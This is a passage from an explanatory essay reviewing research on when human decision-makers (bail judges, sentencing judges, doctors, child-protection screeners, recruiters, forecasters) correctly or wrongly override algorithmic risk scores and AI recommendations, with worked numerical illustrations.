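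Many American judges also see a risk score. One of the best known, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime on separate six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local policy, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

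Risk scores make many errors that a judge could catch. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six scoring tools, in which a defendant who went on to fail had a higher score than one who didn't about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge releases 40 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 40 fail. The failure rate is 30%, but whether the judge chose well also depends on how the other 60 would have behaved if released, which nobody can see.

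| | If 20% of the jailed would have failed | If 50% of the jailed would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 40 released | 12 | 12 |
| Would-be failures among the 60 jailed | 12 | 30 |
| Failure rate if the judge had released everyone | 24% | 42% |
| Expected failures if the judge had picked 40 at random | 9.6 | 16.8 |

In the first case, the judge jailed people who were safer than those released, and would have done better by choosing at random, while in the second the judge did much better than chance. The court's records look the same in both cases, which is known as the selective labels problem.

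The easiest solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. This underrates a judge who has useful information that the score leaves out. If the judge jails a man because he has threatened a witness, he is probably more dangerous than released defendants with the same score, but the assumption treats him as equally dangerous.

A more cautious approach is to calculate the results twice, once as if every jailed defendant would have failed if released and once as if none would have. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried this on bail decisions in a large American city. They could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

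A better method is possible where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so researchers can use the lenient judges' records to see how some of the people strict judges would jail behave after release. Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in an influential 2018 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. They estimated that an algorithm could have reduced failures by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. But the judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so they were not overruling it.

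### Why the release rates have to match

Even when every outcome is known, comparing failure rates can mislead if the judge and the model release different numbers of defendants. In the second column of the table, 42 of the 100 defendants would fail if released. Suppose a model would release 80 of them, of whom 28 would fail. Its failure rate would be 35%, higher than the judge's 30%. If it released only the 40 defendants it rates as safest, 8 would fail, or 20%. The model ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does, and its failure rate is higher only because its cut-off is more lenient.

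Deciding how many defendants to release depends partly on values, while identifying the risky ones takes skill. Comparing the judge with the model at the same release rate separates the two. A judge who overrules the model only to be stricter will still follow its ranking, and so will have the same failure rate as the model at that stricter cut-off. If their failure rates differ at the same release rate, it is because they disagree about who is riskier.

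### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) made this comparison for judges who saw a risk score, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. The algorithm recommended detention only for defendants with the highest new-crime score, about 16% of cases.

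The judges could override the algorithm's recommendations for any reason, and they overrode 18% of them. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

The court ran day and night, with judges on rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time were assigned to judges almost at random. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate of the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. The line's value there, 14.7% with a standard error of one percentage point, estimates the failure rate if all defendants were released.

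The researchers repeated this for defendants at or below each of several risk scores. For example, they estimated a failure rate of 13.8% for the group the algorithm recommended releasing. They joined these estimates into a curve of the algorithm's failure rate at any release rate, then compared each judge's failure rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, though they could have matched it by following its ranking. On average, the judges' failure rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate. About 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

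The study's averages show how poor the judges' choices were. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those failed. If 14.7% of all defendants would have failed, then only about 9% of the people in jail would have failed, so the judges would have jailed the safer people, as in the first column of the table. The 9% is rough, because raising the 14.7% by two standard errors would raise the 9% to about 21%. The 69% is also imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge for each group and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse.

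Cash bail may partly explain the judges' poor results. The study counts defendants as detained if they failed to pay, so when a judge sets bail at a few thousand dollars, detention depends partly on whether the defendant has the money. This can lead to dangerous defendants being released and safe ones being jailed. The judges who did worst set cash bail more often, and their results were particularly poor when they did.

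### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck probably doesn't explain all the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

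To find out why, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a "high-skill" group, whose failure rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and a "low-skill" group, whose rates averaged 3.5 points above it. A judge counted as high-skill unless the estimated chance that they did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, so some judges in that group probably did worse too.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only statistically significant result among many characteristics, and only barely significant, so it could easily be chance.

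The difference between high-skill and low-skill judges seems to come from private information, which the algorithm doesn't have. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's data, then estimated the failure rate if the judges had always followed their usual pattern. The rates were almost the same for both groups and slightly above the algorithm's. High-skill judges did better than their own pattern, so whatever made them depart from it was useful, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

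The case reports and a survey of 28 of the judges suggest which factors influenced each group. Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or had an address in another state, although neither fact was a particularly good sign of risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation was a better sign of risk. In the survey, low-skill judges gave more weight to race, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay.

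Low-skill judges also seemed to react to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates hardly changed. The standard error is 2.2 points for each group, so the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance if the two estimates are independent. Still, the low-skill judges' reaction is hard to defend, because the other defendants had nothing to do with the earlier crime and the effect disappeared within days or weeks.

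The high-skill judges were 12.8 points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions related to drugs or alcohol. If supervision or treatment prevents some failures, these judges may have improved results partly by helping the people they released, without being much better at choosing whom to release.

The setting also limits how far the study's findings apply to judges elsewhere. These judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't on paper. A judge who questions defendants and hears from both lawyers might gain useful information that the risk score lacks, or might only be distracted more.

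### A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial in Dane County that gave the judge the PSA risk score in a random half of cases. The same judge decided cases in both groups. The trial assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

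| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched it | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Signature bond when it favoured cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail when it favoured a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 points, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Without the left-hand column, a reader might wrongly conclude that the judge was following the PSA three times in four. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges with the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in these counts 70% is the agreement rate for cases in which the judge didn't see it.

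Randomisation also avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose that, per 100 defendants, the judge releases 60 who stay out of trouble in one group and 57 in the other. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of safe people, so the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about three more of them in the second group. Researchers can calculate this difference without knowing which people they were or how many safe people there were in total.

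Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method and found that the PSA made no significant difference to the judge's share of wrong decisions, either overall or by race or gender. Their data were interim, so the final results could differ. An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky.

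Recommendations can change judges' decisions, even though the effect was small in one county. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge personally. For example, a judge may find it safer to release someone when an official tool has advised it.

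Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had been followed automatically. No case in the trial was decided that way, but in about 70% of the disagreements the judge had released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. The researchers could see how those defendants behaved, which let them set informative upper and lower limits on the results of following the PSA. They found that this would have led to more mistakes than the judge made, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble.

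The comparison here differs from the one for the 62 judges, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in 25%, so their release rates did not match. Ben-Michael and colleagues' main measure also counts an unnecessary bail order and a harmful release as equally bad. Only about 5% of the cases led to a new violent offence, so a tool that recommends bail for 36% of defendants will be wrong about roughly 30% of all defendants even if it catches every future violent offender. Releasing everyone would be wrong only about 5% of the time. Stricter rules will therefore tend to look worse on this measure, however well they rank people by risk.

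The trial is therefore good evidence that the PSA's cut-off was too strict for anyone who considers the two errors equally bad. The 2020 analysis similarly concluded that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county considers failures serious enough. The trial is much weaker evidence that the judge was better at recognising risk. The judge may also have been unusually good, like the top tenth of judges in the other study.

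### Sentencing in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies a tool that judges use at a later stage, when sentencing people for serious crimes. Virginia introduced the tool in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. It recommends some of them for *diversion*, a punishment other than prison.

Judges did respond to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But the study detected no improvement in public safety or fall in imprisonment, partly because judges often departed from the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, age, marital status and employment helped predict which defendants would receive more lenient sentences than the tool advised. Black defendants tended to receive longer ones.

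The researchers also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every diversion recommendation. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The overrides did harm when measured against the legislature's main aim, though they may have helped a little if reoffending is the only measure.

The simulation has the weakness described earlier, because it assumes people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned the more dangerous people at each score, following the tool would have led to more reoffending than the simulation predicts. The Virginia study was also observational, unlike the Wisconsin trial, so it is harder to rule out the effects of other changes in the state's courts.

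### When judges get used to a score

All these results could change as judges gain experience. In a 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges might instead come to trust a tool too much, or learn when it is reliable.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a trial should separate. The *immediate effect* is the change when someone first uses a tool. The *habituation effect* is the further change after they have used it for a while. Together these make up the *global effect*, the difference between always having the tool and never having it. The *skilling effect* is the difference between someone who has just lost the tool and someone who never had it.

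Suppose, with invented figures, that judges make these shares of wrong decisions:

| Judge's experience | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 20% |
| Is using it for the first time | 16% |
| Has used it for a year and still has it | 19% |
| Has used it for a year and then loses it | 23% |

The tool immediately cuts the error rate by 4 points, but habituation adds 3 back, so the global benefit is only 1 point. Judges who lose the tool do 3 points worse than if they had never had it. A trial that switches the tool on and off for a judge who is used to it would compare error rates of about 19% and 23%. The measured benefit would be about 4 points, even though most of that comes from the judge having become worse at working without the tool.

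The Wisconsin trial switched the PSA on and off in this way, but the error could also run in the opposite direction. If the judge learned from the PSA which facts matter and used that knowledge in cases without it, both groups would improve and the trial would show little difference. Imai and colleagues looked for effects of earlier cases on later ones and found none, but acknowledged their test may have been too weak to detect them.

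Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how users adapt to the tool. They propose giving some people the tool throughout a trial, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. The design requires many decision-makers, so it wouldn't work with one judge. It also measures adaptation to a tool that stays the same, but a court may update its tool just as judges are learning its weaknesses.

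The study of 62 judges doesn't measure adaptation either, but unfamiliarity with risk scores in general probably doesn't explain its results. The city had introduced scores in the mid-2000s, about a decade before the study began.

### When judges have other goals

A defender of the judges could reply that a risk score predicts one thing while the law may require a judge to consider several. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff* problem. If a judge gives a young first offender a short sentence because prison would be out of proportion to the crime, a later offence doesn't prove that the sentence was wrong.

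This objection is strongest for sentencing, where judges can consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Those goals could justify many of the departures in Virginia, including some that increased imprisonment, but they can't justify giving black defendants longer sentences because of their race. A racial pattern alone doesn't reveal each judge's motive, but a judge who claims to be pursuing another goal should be able to name it and apply it to defendants of every race.

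Goals other than those the algorithm predicts are a much weaker explanation for the bail judges' results in Angelova and colleagues' study, because the law there told judges to consider only the risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Judges might still have cared more about some of these outcomes than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, and found similar results. When they weighted each outcome by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse within every group the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, so a preference for leniency towards one of these groups can't explain most of the shortfall.

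These checks can't rule out that judges are pursuing goals the data don't record. A judge might release a risky defendant because the defendant is a sick parent's only caregiver. But such a goal would have to be common enough to affect most judges' results, and it would not explain why release rates fell after an unrelated violent case.

Another approach is to assume much less about what judges want. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Rambachan, which reanalysed Kleinberg and colleagues' data while allowing for a wider range of preferences. At least 20% of judges still made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Results improved when an algorithm made the decisions in the kinds of cases where judges made these mistakes, but whether it should make all the decisions depended on what society wants from bail.

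Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. Police never learn of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where officers patrol, so a defendant from a heavily policed area may look riskier than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere. A judge who allows for this could predict crime well and still score badly on arrests. Missed court dates depend much less on policing, and the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did no better when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

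## Why do people miss a model's errors and overrule it when it is right?

Some causes of bad overrides have little to do with the model. The less skilled bail judges grew stricter after an unrelated violent case, and loan officers did worse when they were tired or behind on their targets. But people also misjudge the model itself. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement.

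Telling people to trust a model more, or to trust it less, mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer with a $d'$ of 1, a modest ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, overturns 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer catches about 26 errors and creates 45, leaving 119 wrong decisions. If a manager worried about automation bias urges more suspicion, and the reviewer starts overturning 20% of correct recommendations, they will catch 56 errors but create 180, leaving 224. Reducing both kinds of error requires better information or more skill. A reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 who overturned 5% of correct recommendations would catch 64 errors and still create 45, leaving 81.

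### A heart-sound classifier that stopped working

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a tool fails. Its 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

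The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. Even in the first block, they would have done better by following every recommendation. In the other three blocks, they did better than the failing system but worse than participants did unaided, as measured by the answers that half of them had to give before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly from block to block, so the decline probably came from the bad advice rather than from harder recordings.

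This is clearest in the last block, where the answers were yes or no and the system was always wrong. Its answer differed from a participant's only when the participant was right, so anyone who switched to the system's answer gave up a correct one.

Schlicker and colleagues had expected that forming a view first would protect people, but in the last block, participants who answered first were correct in 52% of their final answers, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it doesn't support the idea that it helps.

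Few participants realised anything was wrong. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The last block even gave them an extra clue, because the picture of the sound wave came from a different recording. Those who answered first also lost confidence in their unaided answers, although these were as accurate as before.

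### Why deferring can seem reasonable

They may have doubted themselves because a doctor who disagrees with a more accurate system is usually the one who is wrong. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. If the system really is 96% accurate, the two will disagree in about 22% of cases, and the system will be right in six out of seven of those, so it makes sense to defer to it. If its accuracy has dropped to 60%, they will disagree in 44% of cases, and the doctor will be right in about 73% of those.

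So the doctor should stop deferring, but the only sign of this is that the doctor and the system now disagree in four cases out of ten instead of two, which the doctor could easily blame on a run of difficult recordings. When the system is always wrong, they disagree in eight cases out of ten, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But someone who still believes the 96% figure may conclude that their own hearing is at fault. The experiment's procedure did not include telling participants the right answers, which would have shown them whether they or the system had been wrong.

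Overestimating a system's accuracy can't be the only reason people follow its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

Experience helps people catch a model's errors, but even experienced people miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and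 46%.

Because researchers invented the errors in both studies, the results depend on the kinds of errors they chose and on the laboratory setting, but not on how good AI was at the time. Participants in the heart-sound study had no patient to examine and no other test results, whereas a doctor in a clinic would have more information but less time.

### A fault in a child-protection score

Workers on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped much better with a faulty model. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the case becomes a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. For a time, a software fault made the system read some of a family's records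 as zeros, so some scores were wrong.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Most were the same or very close. But among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

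The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the system flagged a case for mandatory investigation, they overrode it 34% of the time overall and 43% of the time when the flag was a mistake. They were paying some attention to the right things, but they still investigated the other 57% of families flagged in error.

The workers had been paying attention to the model. After its introduction, the share of truly high-scoring cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

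These workers had more to check the model against than the doctors in the heart-sound trial did. They had the phone call, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's records, where the correct figures still appeared even when the model had read them as zeros. If a score seemed low for a family with a long history of investigations, the worker could see that history. The doctors had only the recording that the system was supposedly judging. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

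Nothing in the study indicates that workers noticed the fault. A worker who based a decision partly on the call and the records would tend to agree with the correct score, which used many of the same records, even without suspecting that the displayed score was wrong. Workers may therefore have protected families from the fault's effects without helping anyone find and repair it.

The study also measures mistakes against the model's corrected score, which can be wrong too. The later decisions to open a case are a better test, but the social workers who made them may have relied on the same records, and nobody visited the families the hotline screened out.

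### Do people try less when the model is better?

Checking takes effort, and the better a model is, the less often checking catches an error. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes this with a simple economic model. Suppose a reviewer can always find the right answer by studying a case, but values avoiding that effort a tenth as much as getting the answer right. They will study the case only if the chance that the model is wrong exceeds 10%. Suppose also that the model gives no sign of which cases are doubtful. If it is 85% accurate, the reviewer checks every case and the final accuracy is 100%. If it is 92% accurate, the reviewer checks none and the final accuracy is 92%.

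Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge whether job applicants had enough mathematical ability for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so he could check the recruiters' judgments against the test results. The recruiters worked with no AI or with one of three tools, and knew roughly how accurate their tool was. The table gives adjusted averages for the main part of the experiment.

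| Tool's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' final accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, which supports the idea that a better model makes people less attentive. It's much less clear that being less attentive made recruiters less accurate. The two groups' accuracy differed by one point, which could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.5$). The difference was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance only when the score also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each answer.

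The table also shows that recruiters often overrode the tools needlessly. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have gained about 11 points by accepting everything it recommended. In the last row, recruiters were told that the perfect tool was right more than 99% of the time, yet they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, all of which were correct.

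The experiment doesn't justify giving people a worse model to keep them attentive. Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters without a tool were right only 72% of the time, so there was little to gain from more of their attention. Collins also notes that the instructions described one tool as having performed "very well" and the other "well", so it's hard to know whether the recruiters reacted to the accuracy figures or to the praise.

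### Losing faith after seeing mistakes

The best-known explanation for needless overrides is that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a model's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five studies with nearly 2,400 people. In some studies, participants used application details to forecast how well business students had done. In others, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Before making the forecasts that counted, they chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

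The model was the better choice in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts of the students' results, and almost twice as large in forecasts of the airline rankings. Yet participants who had watched the model make practice forecasts and had seen the true results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. This happened even though most of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better.

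In the largest study, people who had seen neither the model's forecasts nor their own rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The average was 3.34 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors, which were about twice as large as the model's, didn't significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had to accept or reject the model for all the forecasts that counted, so the studies don't directly measure how people override individual recommendations. They may also make people seem more averse to algorithms than they generally are. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than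 in the human forecasts until they saw the model make mistakes.

That may also help to reconcile these studies with the heart-sound trial, where people kept relying on a much worse system. The business-school forecasters saw the true answer after each practice case, so they could easily see the model's errors, while the doctors had to infer their system's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related distinction between diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, and predicting what people will do. Research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis and similar tasks, while research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned prediction. Even the best possible forecast of a student's success will often be wrong, so people who abandon a model whenever they see it make mistakes will also abandon good models.

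This makes some obvious remedies risky. Showing staff a model's past errors could make them more alert, but could also make them reject a model that still outperforms them. Advertising the model's accuracy could prevent that, but the 96% figure in the heart-sound trial may have made participants less likely to catch errors.

### Using the same weight in every case

People can also trust a model about the right amount on average and still override it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied people who predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help and sometimes knew something the algorithm didn't. Participants tended to mix their own forecast and the algorithm's in a fixed proportion, whether or not they had useful private information. The researchers call this *naïve advice weighting*.

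Suppose a bakery's model predicts sales of 100 loaves a day. The manager's guesses are usually 30 too high, and the manager always averages them with the model's prediction. On one day, the manager knows that a nearby school has ordered 60 extra loaves.

| | Model | Manager's own forecast | Half-and-half | Model plus the school's order | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 130 | 115 | 100 | 100 |
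| Day of the school's order | 100 | 190 | 145 | 160 | 160 |

If the manager averages the model's forecast with their own, they bake 15 loaves too many on the ordinary day and 15 too few on the day of the school's order. The average error is zero, so someone who checked only for bias would find nothing wrong. Changing the weights doesn't help much. If the manager gave their own forecast a weight of two-thirds, they would get the school's order right but bake 20 loaves too many on every ordinary day. The manager should instead start from the model's figure and add only the size of the order.

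In the first experiment, this habit increased prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it combined them. This presumably helped people work out what they knew that the algorithm didn't. In a third, teaching people to stop averaging and base any change only on their private information reduced error by 34%. Unlike a general warning to trust the algorithm more or less, these remedies can reduce both kinds of mistake. But they depend on people being able to recognise their private information and estimate its effect, which is easier when that information is about a school's order than when it is about a borrower's character.

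Companies that forecast sales have a similar problem. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, where staff could adjust a computer's figures before using them to plan supplies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

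Large changes probably do better than small ones because people make large changes when they know something specific, such as the date of a promotion, and small ones when they only feel that the figure looks wrong. As with overlays on loss forecasts, a small change in the right direction nearly always improves accuracy, so if small changes do harm on average, the people making them probably have little idea whether the forecast is too high or too low. The poor record of upward changes suggests optimism, but people may also raise forecasts because they fear running out of stock. In that case, some of the "errors" were deliberate and may have been worth their cost.

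### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

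Two tasks from a single study, with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of participants, illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. The bird result supports this, because people who settled disagreements with the AI by tossing a coin would have scored between the two solo scores of 73% and 81%. To reach 90%, they had to recognise which of the AI's answers were better than their own. In the hotel task, the combined score of 69% lies between the two solo scores, so random choices could have produced it.

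The averages are weaker evidence for this explanation, because we would see the same pattern if advice improved everyone's decisions by a moderate amount. A person who started ahead of the AI would do better with its advice than either would alone, while a person who started far behind would still fall short of the AI. The AI's advice improved people's results more when the AI was the better of the two (by 0.74) than when the person was (by 0.46). So people used a lot of the AI's good advice, but not enough to avoid the shortfall of 0.54.

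Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, but the type of task did. Combining people with AI reduced performance in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. The combination did better when people created something, such as a text or an image, although the average gain in these tasks was not clearly different from zero.

Results varied widely between experiments, and researchers chose tasks that were convenient to study. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's. If AI is now better than people at more of these tasks, adding a person would make results worse on more of them, unless people have also become better at using AI.

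### More recent evidence from medicine

Radiologists were an early example of people showing both failures. A 2023 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two, the double-counting that Amin and colleagues later modelled. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

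Newer studies still find doctors rejecting AI's advice, sometimes for good reasons. The cardiologists studied by Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) often rejected an imaging tool's findings, and some did so far more than others. They mostly said this was because the tool couldn't consider the patient's history, other illnesses and wider circumstances. These are real examples of private information, but a doctor's explanation for a rejection doesn't prove that the rejection was correct.

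Mahdavi and colleagues also call it paradoxical that cardiologists with more confidence in AI needed to be surer of their own diagnosis before disregarding the tool. This seems rational, since overruling a more accurate model takes stronger evidence, as the break-even rates showed earlier.

Some people hardly respond to advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which tested AI help in detecting a narrowed heart valve, one cardiologist had low accuracy without the AI and did no better with it. For the other four, the chance of rating a patient with the condition above one without it rose from 86.6% to 89.4%. But the researchers calculated this after seeing the results and left out the cardiologist who hadn't improved, so it overstates how much the AI helped the group as a whole. AI assistance would also be less useful if the people with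 the most to gain from it tend to ignore it.

Doctors can also ignore the device itself. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports on a large trial in British general practices. Introducing an AI stethoscope did not significantly increase heart failure diagnoses overall, mainly because many doctors didn't use it consistently. Doctors who used it as intended diagnosed heart conditions faster and more often, but they may have been more attentive to begin with, or have used it on the patients who looked most ill.

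Language models create a different risk, because they can give a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reviews a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated how well five language models handled 15 complex heart-surgery cases. The surgeons then saw answers written by experts and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% the other way, which suggests they had at first been too easily convinced, although some of the changes may reflect deference to the experts instead of errors by the models. Newer models have long since overtaken the best of the five, OpenAI's o1. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot if the arguments for them are also more persuasive.

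The person using a tool can also cause the errors they are supposed to catch. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators each scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI was right about two to five of the patients, depending on the operator, because the angle, pressure and focus of the scan affect the image. The operators' biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the problem is general. An operator who takes a poor image may misread it in the same way as the AI, and then treat the AI's agreement as confirmation.

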